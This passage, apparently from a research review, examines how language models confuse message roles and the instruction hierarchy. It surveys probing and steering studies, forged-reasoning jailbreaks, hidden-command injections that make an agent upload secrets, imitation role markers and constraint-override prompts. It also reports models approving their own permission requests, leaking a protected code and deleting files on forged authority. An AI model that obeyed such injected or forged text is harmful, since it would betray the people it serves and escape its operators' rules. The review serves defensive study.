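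A likely reason is that system messages nearly always come first in training data, so being early in the text almost always coincides with being a system message. Wang and colleagues had already seen signs of this in behaviour, since their fine-tuned models used closeness to the start of the text as one of two shortcuts in place of the real role. This overlap between position and role may also explain why other researchers have found that system instructions have less effect as system prompts get longer. So far the result covers only one model, and Ye and colleagues caution that training on system prompts varies widely between developers.

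### From role scores to behaviour

A model could have confused role scores and still behave well, so Ye and colleagues also tested whether the scores correlate with successful attacks. Their main test used forged reasoning. Models are supposed to act on the conclusions of their own reasoning without working them out again, so this reasoning is the most trusted text in the sequence. They had another model write passages in the style of the target model's reasoning, each concluding that a harmful request was acceptable, then put these passages in the user's message.

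The tests used 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark on six OpenAI models from 2025. The models complied with 0 to 4% of the requests without the forged passages and about 60% on average with them. With the passages, compliance ranged from 17% for the most resistant GPT-5 model to more than 80% for o4-mini and both gpt-oss models. Passages with nonsensical justifications worked about as well as those with plausible ones (60% against 63%), so it seems the models weren't evaluating the argument at all.

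The researchers then had each passage reworded in ordinary prose with its argument intact, and average success fell from 61% to 10%. Normalising only the sentence structure lowered it to 26%, and replacing a single common phrase lowered it to 42%. On gpt-oss-20b, the average reasoning score was 79% for the original passages, 68% for the model's genuine reasoning and 29% for the reworded passages.

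Each request was tried with an original and a reworded passage, for 626 attempts in total. When Ye and colleagues sorted these by the reasoning score of the inserted passage, success rose from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest. Part of this rise just repeats the effect of rewording, because original passages mostly have high scores and reworded ones low scores. In *role confusion sounding like the cause is indistinguishable*, Mogford repeated the experiment on one consumer graphics card and found the same overall pattern. But within a single style, the score largely failed to predict which attacks would succeed.

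The agent experiment is cleaner because it varied only the text around a fixed command. The researchers gave gpt-oss-20b Wikipedia pages to summarise and hid in them a command to upload a file of secrets. They placed this command in 212 templates. Some stated in plain words that a user or a tool had written it, some imitated the chat formats of other models, and some gave no hint of a role. The researchers took the user score from the command's own tokens, so the surrounding text did not count towards it directly.

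Across 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest user scores to 70% in the group with the highest. Templates that declared a user role made up 24% of the collection but all of the top 5% by user score. An unsupported claim in ordinary words thus moved the command's hidden states in the same direction as a real user marker does. In a logistic regression that controlled for the declared role, a 0.1 increase in user score still multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

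Edelman and colleagues also find that models mix cues from content and structure. The same confusion can arise without an attacker. According to Ye and colleagues, Claude models sometimes write something that sounds like a user's instruction and then treat it as a real one in later turns. An agent that needs a user's permission before it sends an email could then approve its own request.

### What a shared direction establishes

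Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the hidden states. A toy example with hidden states of two numbers can show that their probes support a narrower claim.

Suppose a reasoning marker adds (1, 1) to the hidden state and a reasoning-like style adds (3, 0). Neutral text shows only the marker's effect, so a probe trained on it might learn the weights (1, 1). The marker then adds 2 to the probe's reasoning score, and the style adds 3. Text in a reasoning-like style with the wrong marker therefore scores higher than neutral text with the reasoning marker, as in the experiments. But the second number in the hidden state still identifies the marker exactly, whatever the style, and later layers could use it.

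Training did not push the probe to find that second number, because style never varied in the training data. Ye and colleagues allow for this in a footnote, where they call marker and style the same feature only "up to overlapping linear projections". The experiments show that the two overlap along the probe's direction, but not that the model has stopped representing the marker separately. To test that, one would train a probe on text in which marker and style vary independently, and check whether any direction encodes the marker alone.

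Public summaries differ on this point. Schneier (2026), in *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*, wrote that models learn the style of each role's text "and not just the tags", which the evidence supports. Willison took the paper to confirm that models cannot tell their privileged text from untrusted input. That may turn out to be right, but the probes tested only a few directions in the hidden states, and his claim is about all of them.

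A related experiment gives some reason to doubt the stronger reading. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) probed two small models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, for whether a command was something to carry out or just material to process. They varied quotation marks independently of this status, training the probes on one pairing of the two and testing them on the reverse. The probes ranked a random instruction above a random piece of data 92% of the time, where chance is 50%. A classifier that used only features such as length and punctuation scored 51%. These models therefore represented a command's status separately from whether it was in quotation marks. But the status came from the user's wording, such as a request to summarise a note, rather than from a role marker, so the same independence may not hold for markers.

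### Does the role signal cause the behaviour?

A probe's score could predict successful attacks without causing them. Mogford compares it to a thermometer reading, which predicts illness but doesn't cause it. Steering is the obvious way to test for causation.

In a test of forged reasoning on 16 harmful requests, Mogford steered along the probe's reasoning direction, which changed the score but left the attack success rate flat. This is only weak evidence that the role signal doesn't affect behaviour, because the steering method also had little effect in a control. The control steered along the difference between successful and failed attacks, which should have changed behaviour if any steering could, but success fell only from 25% to 19% in one condition and from 75% to 62% in the other.

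A stronger method, patching, replaces hidden states from one run with those from another. When Mogford replaced the original passage's hidden states with those of a reworded version, success fell from 75% to 25%. A random change of the same size had the same effect, so this test didn't isolate the role signal either. About 95% of the difference between original and reworded passages lay outside the probe's role directions. Mogford leaned towards the bystander view because of this and the weak prediction within a single style, but left the question open.

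Charles Ye, commenting on LessWrong as charlescye, largely accepted the findings. Ye wrote that the directions the probes recover are measurements taken downstream of the model's role feature, and that steering experiments done for the paper had also given results that were not robust. The paper's causal claim rests instead on the agent experiment, which uses what economists call an instrumental variables argument. This kind of argument relies on something that shifts the suspected cause and can affect the outcome only through that cause. Here the template is the instrument, role confusion is the suspected cause, and a successful attack is the outcome.

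Ye argued by elimination. The attack's success can't cause the user score, because the researchers measured the score before the model generated anything. A hidden third factor remains possible, but it would have to respond to real role markers when the words are held constant, respond to false declarations too, and influence whether the model complies. Ye argued that anything that does all this is either role identity or part of it.

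The weak point is the condition that the template affects success only through role. A template that presents the command as a field in a block of structured data may make it look less like a request from anybody. If looking like a request counts as part of role identity, as it would under Ye's argument, then role confusion comes close to meaning "whatever makes text look like something to obey", and the claim that it causes obedience becomes less informative. Ye conceded that the forged-reasoning experiment is harder to defend, since rewording a passage changes many things at once.

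Direct evidence came from *steering role confusion*, a follow-up by participants in CAMBRIA, a programme run by the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which had also supported the original paper. They again used gpt-oss-20b and a fixed command on a web page, declaring the command as a user's in one version and as a tool's in the other. They averaged the difference between the two versions' hidden states at layer 11 and added this vector to the command's tokens, running 50 attempts at each strength. When the command was declared as a tool's, attack success rose from almost 0 to nearly 80% as they steered harder towards "user". Steering the other way brought it down to nearly 0.

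The text stayed the same as the steering strength changed, so the hidden states at the command must have caused the change in behaviour. This is the best evidence so far for the causal claim, at least for user commands on this model. It doesn't settle what the vector represents, because the vector carries every effect of the declarations, including any unrelated to role. This method hasn't been tried on the reasoning role, and a comment under the post mentions five people who tried steering on forged reasoning and failed.

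### The causal link on other models

All attack experiments with probes so far used gpt-oss-20b. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026), a Microsoft study of steering as a defence, compared that model with Qwen3-30B, one of Ye and colleagues' four models. On gpt-oss-20b, steering along the role direction alone changed attack success, and successful injections had higher user scores than blocked ones at all 12 layers examined. On Qwen3-30B, the user score did not predict success, and steering along the role direction at a comparable strength had no effect. Steering did work on Qwen3-30B along a different direction, which Russinovich had fitted to the contrast between injections the model followed and those it resisted.

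On Qwen3-30B, therefore, user-sounding text keeps most of its user score inside tool markers, but that score seems to have little to do with whether attacks succeed. Even on gpt-oss-20b, the probe usually scored the injected text as more tool-like than the legitimate record beside it, so an injection evidently doesn't need to score as user text in absolute terms. Russinovich calls the role signal "a model-specific correlate", and it is hard to conclude more from two models.

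Yu and colleagues found a similar split on Qwen-2.5-7B. Steering along their direction for "instruction or data" left the attack success rate in AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace near its starting value of 34.6%, whereas steering along a direction fitted to successful and failed attacks lowered it to 21.2%. In simple tool-choice tasks, swapping the component along the instruction-or-data direction changed 82 to 98% of choices at layers 18 to 22 but none at layers 8 to 16, even though a probe could already detect the distinction before layer 18. A steering experiment may therefore fail because it intervenes too early, or because it uses a direction that identifies the role but has little effect on behaviour.

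Role scores also vary in how well they work as warning signs. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) rebuilt the probes for a Qwen and a Gemma model and used the system score of untrusted text as a predictor. Its results ranged from 63% to 82% on the same scale, where 50% is chance. That is too poor for a filter to rely on, though the test was exploratory and used a different role score from the one in the agent experiment.

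### Perceiving roles or recognising attacks

Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist injections by memorising attacks, not by perceiving roles. This would explain why skilled people almost always defeat models that score nearly perfectly on benchmarks. But a model could also resist an injection because the request doesn't fit the task. The library's model might refuse to send the email because the visitor asked only about closing times, even if it had no accurate role signal and had never seen a similar attack. The steering results also suggest that gpt-oss-20b does use evidence about role, since steering a command towards "tool" made the model ignore the command. A model with a real but unreliable role signal and some ability to judge which requests fit the task would produce much the same results.

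The argument about drawbacks does not depend on the two options being the only ones. If a model can't distinguish forged reasoning from its own, its only defense is to rely less on all reasoning. An attacker can then keep adjusting the forgery until the model accepts it, and the model's written reasoning becomes a poorer guide to why it acts. Likewise, a model that learns to treat every request to upload a file as suspicious will sometimes refuse a user who is entitled to ask.

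In their June 2026 write-up, Ye and colleagues report that closed frontier models can now mostly defend against forged reasoning. In their view, the models have probably become suspicious of any reasoning that sounds unlike their own, and still don't track roles correctly. On LessWrong, charlescye attributes this to heavy adversarial training and adds, anecdotally, that the models best at noticing tampering with their earlier output also tend to resist injections best.

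The improvement is real, but the explanation is still a conjecture. Outsiders can't check whether closed models have also become better at representing roles, because role probes need access to hidden states, which the models' owners don't provide. If the explanation is right, the models still judge by style and have only become stricter about it.

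## Do models recognise which role has authority but fail to act on it?

Suppose the library's system text tells the model to answer only in English, and a visitor asks for an answer in French. If the model replies in French, it may have failed to recognise that the English-only rule came from the system. Or it may have recognised where both instructions came from but given the system's no priority. A clearer role marker could help only with the first failure.

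Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a training dataset from OpenAI, define priority exactly. The instructions of role *i* allow a set of replies *C*ᵢ. Starting with the set *B*₀ of all possible replies, one goes down the ranking of roles and computes

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if the two sets share a reply, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

A reply can't be both in French and only in English, so under this rule the model disregards the visitor's request. To apply the rule, a model needs to know each instruction's role and how the roles rank in authority.

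### How often the system message loses

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, tested six models from 2024 on pairs of contradictory constraints that a program can check, such as English against French, or at least 300 words against fewer than 50. They combined 100 writing tasks with six such pairs. They put one constraint from each pair in the system message and the other in the user message, then swapped them, for a total of 1,200 prompts. The table gives the percentage of replies that followed the constraint with priority. The last column is for prompts with labelled constraints and a statement in the user message of which one should win.

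| Model | One constraint, no conflict | Conflict, priority from system role | Conflict, priority stated in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 | 10.1 | 53.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3 | 6.8 | 52.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.9 | 14.2 | 79.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 20.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4 | 42.7 | 80.7 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 47.0 | 75.1 |

All six models usually followed a constraint that nothing contradicted, but none obeyed the system message in even half of the conflicts. They did much better when the prompt spelled out the ranking. Labels also make the constraints easier to notice, so the ranking may not explain the whole gain. The models can evidently apply a ranking, but the system marker alone rarely makes them do so. They often followed their own preferences instead. For example, when both constraints were in one user message, all six tended to favour lowercase over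 capitals.

Newer models do better. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, which followed the higher-authority instruction in 32.9% to 97.8% of cases overall. The average was 84.6% for conflicts between system and user, but only 69.6% for conflicts between the user and a tool output. Further training also helps. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini by reinforcement learning against a second model that kept revising its conflicting messages. Compliance rose from 84% to 95% on a separate test of system-user conflicts, and from 63.8% to 88.2% against human testers who adapted their attacks.

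### Separating role from position and wording

A low compliance rate alone doesn't show what caused it, because a system message not only has a different role from a user message but also comes first and tends to read like a policy. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, kept the text of each instruction fixed and varied how it reached the model. Each of their 1,080 scenarios has up to five incompatible instructions, such as five ways to capitalise a field name. The instructions come from the operator (the company running the agent), a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a saved memory note. The researchers tested 14 open models, most of them with reasoning both on and off, and scored almost 1.9 million replies. The percentages below exclude replies that followed none of the competing instructions.

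Models followed the first of two conflicting instructions 72 to 95% of the time when both were in the same message. That rate fell by 20 to 61 percentage points when each instruction had its own message.

When an operator instruction in the system message conflicted with a later instruction, Qwen 3 models followed the operator's in only 6 to 17% of cases, and Qwen 3.5 models in 12 to 42%. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which were explicitly trained in the hierarchy, followed it in 63% and 76%. The smaller gpt-oss model often took no action at all, and counting those replies lowers its figure to 35%.

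To isolate the effect of the role, Laddha and colleagues sent the same operator policy first, either in the real system message or in a user message with a label naming the operator. On gpt-oss, which uses a developer message for this purpose, the real role raised the policy's success by 11 to 14 points in formatting tasks and by 19 to 26 points in tasks about the order of steps or refusing an action. The words and their order stayed the same, so gpt-oss must detect something about the role and give it weight.

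When the task was to call a tool or write a file, the real system message did worse than the label in every model, by 6 to 49 points. The placement of the tool definitions may explain this more simply than a role with negative authority would. Chat templates put those definitions in the system or developer message, so the text around the policy also differed between the two versions. The drop disappeared in formatting tasks, which offered no tools for the job.

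The same study tested rankings stated in the prompt by numbering each instruction and telling the model that the lower number wins. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5-122B followed this rule in 95% of the replies that chose an instruction. For the same model, the operator line, placed first in the system message, won 37% of the time. Like the 2024 models, it could apply a ranking, but the system role didn't trigger that ability.

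### What the system channel adds

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, measured the system role's contribution with 41 pairs of opposed constraints on eight models. They ran each constraint alone in the system message, alone in the user message, and against its opposite across the two messages. As a control, they also put both constraints in a single user message. Their "system authority delta" is

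SAD = *S* − *D*,

where *S* is the share of replies that follow the system's constraint in the conflict, and *D* is the share that follow the same constraint when it comes first in the single user message. A positive value means that moving the constraint into the system message helped it. The table also shows how often each model commented on the contradiction in its reply.

| Model | System authority delta | Replies that comment on the conflict (%) |
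|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.45 | 4.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.19 | 15.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.02 | 34.3 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −0.03 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.26 | 6.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.29 | 5.9 |

Balp-Straffon and colleagues divide the models into three groups: the top three respect the hierarchy, the two Gemmas near zero show no channel effect, and the bottom three are "anti-hierarchy" models. Every model followed a constraint given on its own at least 94% of the time, so the constraints themselves weren't too hard.

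Within the Gemma 4 family, the delta rises with size, from −0.03 for E2B to +0.45 for the 31B model. Size alone doesn't explain the regimes, though, because the 70B Llama scores almost as low as the 8B one. Gemma-3-27B's template has no system role and adds the system text to the user's turn, so no marker could settle a conflict between the two, and we would expect a delta near zero. The model comments on the contradiction in a third of its replies, but the system channel has almost no effect on its final choice.

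"Anti-hierarchy" may be too strong a name for the negative scores. The control puts both constraints in one message, where the first has a large advantage, but the conflict condition puts them in separate messages. In the tests by Laddha and colleagues, splitting the instructions into separate user messages lowered the first one's score by at least 20 points. A model could therefore have a delta of −0.29 even if the system role did not weaken the instruction. The positive scores may likewise understate how much the role helps. The only model in both studies, gpt-oss-20b, lost 23 points from the separation in Laddha and colleagues' tests and still had a delta of +0.20 in the other study.

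### A readable outcome is not a readable role

Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts. To test whether the model had any internal signal about these conflicts, Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained probes to predict which side the model would follow from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Their best probe reached an accuracy of 0.97, averaged over the two outcomes so that guessing gives 0.5. A classifier that used only surface features (the constraint pair, the style of each message, and which side had which constraint) reached 0.80. The gap was similar on Qwen2.5-7B (0.95 against 0.75) and gpt-oss-20b (0.93 against 0.77).

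The hidden states therefore contain information about the coming choice that the surface features lack. But this probe predicts what the model will do, whereas the role probes of Ye and colleagues predict where each instruction came from. As the researchers note, any model that produces both outcomes has to encode the difference somewhere before it writes. The system message also came first in every conflict, so the label "followed the system" could equally mean "followed the first instruction". A probe could predict the outcome just as well in a model that had no representation of roles and weighed instructions only by position and emphasis.

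The probes mostly didn't work on new kinds of constraint. On Qwen2.5-7B, probes trained on one category of constraint averaged 0.50 on the others, which is chance, and on gpt-oss-20b they averaged 0.56. Probes that had found a general signal for "the system wins" should work across categories, so these may partly detect a specific plan, such as writing JSON (a structured data format) instead of prose.

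### Readable signals and used signals

Balp-Straffon and colleagues also tested whether changing the signal changes the choice. They trained one probe for each of four constraint pairs at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, averaged the four probe directions, and added the result to the hidden states during generation. System compliance rose from 0.132 to 0.530. They counted only coherent replies because another setting had appeared to reach 0.276, but 98.3% of its output was repetition loops.

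Each of the four pairs appeared in both arrangements, and two of the eight resulting cases didn't improve. In one example, the model avoided the past tense by switching to the future, which the automatic check counted as the present tense that the system instruction required. The average of the four directions worked much better than any one of them at the same strength.

The most accurate probe was a poor steering vector and raised compliance only to 0.156, with refusals and repetition. The way it finds its direction suggests why. It computes

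*w* = Σ⁻¹(*μ*₊ − *μ*₋),

where *μ*₊ and *μ*₋ are the average hidden states before the two outcomes, and Σ describes how the hidden states vary within each outcome. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ favours directions in which the outcomes differ by a small but very consistent amount. Such a difference is ideal for classification, but the later layers may hardly respond to it.

Even before chat models, researchers distinguished between information that can be read from a model's hidden states and information the model uses. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from the hidden states of BERT, an early language model, and measured whether its word predictions got worse. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the predictions depended on it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026)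 found a similar difference between what a probe for true and false statements relied on and what the model used. They broke the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B into thousands of learned features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, while removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%.

Probes can easily detect role markers, so their accuracy tells us little about whether a model has an abstract representation of a text's source. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, trained probes on four open models that identified the format of a text's source with 97.5 to 100% accuracy. Accuracy was already near its ceiling at the earliest layer and fell to chance once Leong removed the delimiters, so the probes were largely reading the delimiters. A more careful test controlled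 for role tokens, position and quotation, but a probe could still perfectly separate two phrasings of the same source. Because the probe could rely on wording, the test gave no evidence of an abstract representation of the source.

Leong also steered seven models along the source direction, and in 1,895 trials this never changed whether the reply mentioned a tool. This is weak evidence that models ignore the source, because Leong measured only that outcome, and the control interventions also had no clear effect on five of the models.

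### System messages and social cues

Models that neglect the system role may still respond to authority described in ordinary words. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) compared system-user conflicts on Llama-3.1-8B with conflicts inside a single user message. In the single-message conflicts, the text attributed the two constraints to a chief executive and an intern, the journal *Nature* and a personal blog, or a majority and a minority. Probes could predict the outcome in every setting, but the probe direction for system-user conflicts was nearly unrelated to the directions for the single-message conflicts.

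Zeng then calculated how much each constraint's tokens contributed, through attention, to the score of the first word of the reply. For every head, this means multiplying the attention weight on a token by the vector the head takes from it, and projecting the result onto the direction of the predicted word. If *C*ₐ is the total for the constraint with priority and *C*ᵦ the total for the other, their shares are

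*S*ₐ = *C*ₐ / (*C*ₐ + *C*ᵦ)  and  *S*ᵦ = *C*ᵦ / (*C*ₐ + *C*ᵦ).

Zeng counts a conflict as detected when the shares have opposite signs, meaning that one constraint raises the word's score and the other lowers it. This happened in 25.6% of system-user prompts and 16.4% of majority-minority prompts. When the conflict was detected, the constraint with priority prevailed in only 10.9% of system-user prompts, compared with 71.7% of majority-minority prompts.

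The opposite signs show only that two pieces of text push one word's score in different directions. The numbers seem to fit a model that registers the system-user conflict and then resolves it the wrong way, but they could also come from a model that doesn't represent the conflict or which text outranks the other. The comparison with social conflicts also changes both the cue and the message boundary, because the social conflicts sit inside a single message.

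Zeng tried to transfer the social cues' authority to the system role, but failed. The attempt used a steering vector, calculated as the average difference between majority-minority and system-user hidden states. In a test with one question, where the system and user set opposite length limits, stronger steering shortened the reply regardless of which one had asked for brevity. Zeng reads this as stronger instruction-following regardless of role, though a general push towards short answers would produce the same result.

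### Noticing the conflict and following the wrong side

A reply that acknowledges the conflict and then follows the wrong instruction would be more direct evidence. Some replies do this, but few acknowledge a conflict. In the system-user tests by Geng and colleagues, the share that did ranged from 0.1% for Qwen to 20.3% for Llama-3.1-70B. When Llama-3.1-8B acknowledged a conflict, it still followed the user half the time. GPT-4o followed the user in 0.7% of such cases, probably because of its hierarchy training. Laddha and colleagues found that at most 2.92% of replies in two-way conflicts flagged the conflict or hedged about it.

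Leong initially reported a much stronger case of a model recognising false authority but obeying it, then withdrew the claim. The experiment asked agents to inspect a forged memory record before acting on it. The record claimed special authority and ordered them to delete files. A keyword search scored GPT-4.1-mini as spotting the forgery in 98.7% of trials and deleting the files in 99.3%. When Leong repeated the experiment and had two other models judge the full replies, at most one of 150 replies called the claim fabricated. The keywords had matched sentences such as "there is no indication that this is a fabricated authority claim". In a new run on ten models, models told to inspect the record deleted the files in 509 replies, and both judges found doubt in only 25 of these.

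Reasoning models offer another way to look, because they write out their deliberation. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, sort each failure by the first step that went wrong:

- In an identification failure, the reasoning omits or misstates a relevant instruction.
- In a resolution failure, it states the instructions correctly but misses the conflict, mistakes a source or picks the wrong winner.
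- In a realisation failure, it reaches the right decision and the reply violates it anyway.

They put 0, 4 or 8 harmless exchanges between a system instruction and a conflicting user message, and had a model classify the failures of three reasoning models. On formatting and wording rules, Qwen3.6-35B mostly failed at resolution when the two instructions were adjacent. As the distance grew, identification failures became the most common kind, because the reasoning no longer mentioned the system's rule. Gemma-4-31B shifted the same way but failed less often. On safety rules, Qwen3.6 mostly failed at resolution, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly failed at realisation. In one realisation failure, the model's reasoning included the rule that a secret code must not appear in the reply, but the model then wrote out its system instructions as pseudocode, including the secret code.

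Kariyappa and Suh acknowledge that written reasoning is an imperfect record of what the network computes. Later layers may have used the system's rule even if the reasoning doesn't mention it, and a correct decision stated in the reasoning may have had little influence on the reply.

Another of their experiments doesn't depend on the reasoning. The system text required Gemma-4-31B to respond only in English, and the user eventually asked for French. With one exchange in between, the model stayed in English 61.7% of the time, and with eight it never did. But when the researchers asked it whether the latest message conflicted with a higher-priority instruction, it answered almost perfectly at every distance, so it could still recover the role and the rule from the context. However, the question prompted the model to look for a conflict and mentioned priorities, so the result doesn't establish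 that the model had detected the conflict when nobody asked.

Kariyappa and Suh then automated that question. A second run of the same model checks the conversation, and if it finds a conflict, it adds a warning to the input before the main run starts again. Under adaptive attacks, this reduced GPT-5.3's failures by 45%. The second run had detected nearly all of the attacks that still succeeded, so in those cases the model broke the system's rule despite having a warning about the conflict in its input.

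### Which failure occurs where

When system and user instructions conflict in short, correctly marked conversations, the evidence suggests that models fail because they don't give the system role priority. The 2024 models and the Qwen models followed a ranking far more reliably when the prompt stated it than when only the system role implied it. Explicit hierarchy training, as in gpt-oss and GPT-5 Mini, strengthens the response to the role. It remains unproven that models without this training represent the system message as having authority and then disregard it. They may represent it only as the text that came first.

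In long conversations, the model also stops applying the system's rule unless something prompts it to, a failure that concerns the instruction more than its role. With injected text on a web page, by contrast, the model can mistake the source because the text sounds like a user. A model trained well to rank roles would then give the attacker's text the user's authority.

In the literal form of this failure, a model states the right decision and then does the opposite. This appears mainly in reasoning models that are protecting a secret and in attacks that succeed despite a warning, and is uncommon elsewhere.

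## Why does training not produce the simple correct rule?

In a standard chat template, a short rule gives the role of every piece of text. The role is the word that follows the last genuine message-opening reserved token before the text. An outsider can't change that role by writing text on a web page, because correctly configured software never turns that text into the reserved token. Models still judge roles partly by the text's style and position, and many accept imitation markers.

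The rule is simple enough for a small neural network to follow. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) wrote down weights for a small transformer (the type of network behind chat models) that follows the rule in every conversation up to a chosen length. The transformer has two layers, with one attention head in each.

### A two-layer circuit for the rule

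Suppose the library's model has read the opening-hours page and is about to reply. The reply already begins with the reserved start token and the role word "model", so the network has to find the role of the previous message.

In the first layer, each token attends to the token just before it. At position *j*, the attention head gives position *k* the score −λ(*j* − *k* − 1)², which is highest at *k* = *j* − 1. If λ is large, almost all the attention goes to that position. The hidden state at "tool" can then record that a genuine start token came immediately before it.

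In the second layer, the network searches back for the latest role word with such a record. It gives position *j* the score

κ*j* + β(*n*ⱼ + *s*ⱼ + η*f*ⱼ)

where *n*ⱼ is 1 if the token is the word "user" or "tool", *s*ⱼ is 1 if the token follows a genuine start token, and *f*ⱼ is 1 if it follows an imitation. Otherwise they are 0. The number η, between 0 and 1, sets how much imitations count. The term κ*j* favours later positions, but β is so large that κ*j* only breaks ties. The table gives the rest of the score for different tokens.

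| Token | Score if η = 0 | Score if η = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| "tool" after a genuine start token | 2β | 2β |
| "user" after an imitation start token | β | 2β |
| "user" in an ordinary sentence | β | β |
| "model" after a genuine start token | β | β |
| Any other word on the page | 0 | 0 |

The head copies +1 from the winning position if the word there is "user" and −1 if it is "tool", and the sign of the result is the network's answer. With η = 0, only role words after genuine start tokens reach 2β, and the latest of them wins. With η = 1, an imitation on the web page also reaches 2β and wins because it comes after the genuine marker.

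Attention is a weighted average, so some weight always goes to positions other than the highest-scoring one. If that position's score leads by at least *d* in a sequence of at most *T* tokens, the others together get at most *T*·exp(−*d*) of the weight. Edelman and colleagues choose λ, κ and β to keep this share below 1/4. The values at the other positions lie between −1 and 1, so the result keeps the right sign and stays more than 1/2 away from zero.

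The proof covers every page an attacker could write, so the sign of this signal depends only on the true marker. The network therefore represents roles faithfully in the strict sense, but it is tiny and its weights were chosen by hand. The scores must also grow with the length of the conversation. For 100,000 tokens, the proof's settings make β larger than five million.

Trained language models often contain the same two-step pattern, called an induction circuit, in which one attention head copies information from the preceding token and another uses it for a lookup. Training can therefore produce a solution of this form.

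### Many rules fit the same data

The next table applies four rules to text in the library's conversations. "Genuine marker" is the correct rule. "Any marker" accepts anything that looks like a marker. "Style" relies on how the text sounds. "Turn order" treats text after a tool call as tool output and text after a finished reply as the visitor's.

| Text | Genuine marker | Any marker | Style | Turn order |
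|---|---|---|---|---|
| The visitor's question about Saturday | user | user | user | user |
| An ordinary opening-hours page | tool | tool | tool | tool |
| A request in plain English, planted on the page | tool | tool | user | tool |
| A bus timetable on the page, after an imitation user marker | tool | user | tool | tool |
| A request on the page, after an imitation user marker | tool | user | user | tool |
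| A request on the page, after an imitation of the model's reply | tool | tool | user | user |

Ordinary training conversations look like the top two rows, where all four rules give the right answer. Training changes a network's weights to reduce its error on the examples, so examples where the rules agree can't favour one rule over another. The rules differ only in the other rows, and ordinary users have no reason to write conversations like those.

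In the two-layer circuit, this agreement is exact. If no conversation contains an imitation start token, *f*ⱼ is 0 everywhere and η drops out of the formula. Edelman and colleagues show that every value of η then produces identical hidden states and role scores. The gradient of the training error with respect to η is therefore zero, so the examples provide no signal to lower η.

The style rule is slightly worse than the other rules even on ordinary data. In the circuit, it gives each word *x* the score

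ℓ(*x*) = log(*p*(*x* | user) / *p*(*x* | tool))

and goes by the sign of a weighted average over nearby words. It sometimes misjudges a short or untypical message, but under suitable conditions its error rate falls exponentially with the number of words it effectively averages. Ordinary data therefore puts some pressure on a network to move from style to structure, but none to distinguish genuine markers from imitations.

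This argument shows that the correct rule is available and that ordinary data doesn't single it out. It takes experiments to find out which rule a network will learn, because the argument doesn't establish this and Edelman and colleagues did not prove that training selects any of these weights.

### Two shortcuts in a controlled experiment

*The Illusion of Role Separation* first tests a version of GPT-3.5 that the researchers had fine-tuned on instruction-hierarchy data. In each of 50 test cases, the system message gave the model a job and a fixed refusal. For example, a finance bot had to turn down requests for specific investment advice, and the user asked for such advice. The researchers then added a sentence to either the user message or the system message telling the model to ignore its constraints.

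The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time when the override was in the user message and 99.2% when it was in the system message. The original model refused 100% of the time in the user case and 74% in the system case. What a model should do when a system message contradicts itself is debatable, but an override from the system should count for more than one from the user. The original model refused much less often when the override came from the system, while the fine-tuned model's refusal rate barely changed, so the training seems to have taught it to refuse whenever an override appeared.

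To prevent models from succeeding by memorising attacks, the researchers next trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 examples without attacks. Each system message set a task, and each user message could be read as either data for that task or a separate request. If the task was to classify questions as fact, opinion or hypothetical, and the user wrote "What if humans could live forever?", the correct reply was "Hypothetical". The tests used real attacks from two online games, Gandalf and Tensor Trust, against a model that was supposed to check passwords. The table shows the percentage of attacks the model resisted.

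| Attack | Before training | After training | After training with swapped examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, summarisation | 10 | 90 | 94 |
| Gandalf, ignoring instructions | 0 | 86 | 94 |
| Tensor Trust, extracting the prompt | 4 | 33 | 96 |
| Tensor Trust, forcing access | 4 | 33 | 72 |

The model had improved greatly, but it still failed on some easy attacks. In one, the user asked for a grammar check of the words "Access Granted", and the model complied. Grammar checking resembled the system tasks in its training data, so the researchers suspected that the model was identifying the system role by the type of task. When they swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the outputs stayed largely the same, because the model was following the text that looked like a familiar task, whichever message contained it.

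The swapped examples in the last column broke this association by placing the familiar tasks in the user message and training the model to ignore them there. Resistance rose on all four tests, but the model now relied on a different shortcut. When the researchers put general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" before the password instruction, the model's accuracy on a simplified attack dropped from 100% to below 50%. Putting the same sentences after the instruction reduced accuracy much less.

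The inserted sentences changed both the meaning of the system message and the instruction's distance from the start. To isolate distance, the researchers inserted tokens with no content, and separately changed only the position numbers that the network receives. In both tests, the further the instruction was from the start, the less the model treated it as an instruction. The model had evidently learned to treat the earliest text as having authority, a rule that fit all its training examples.

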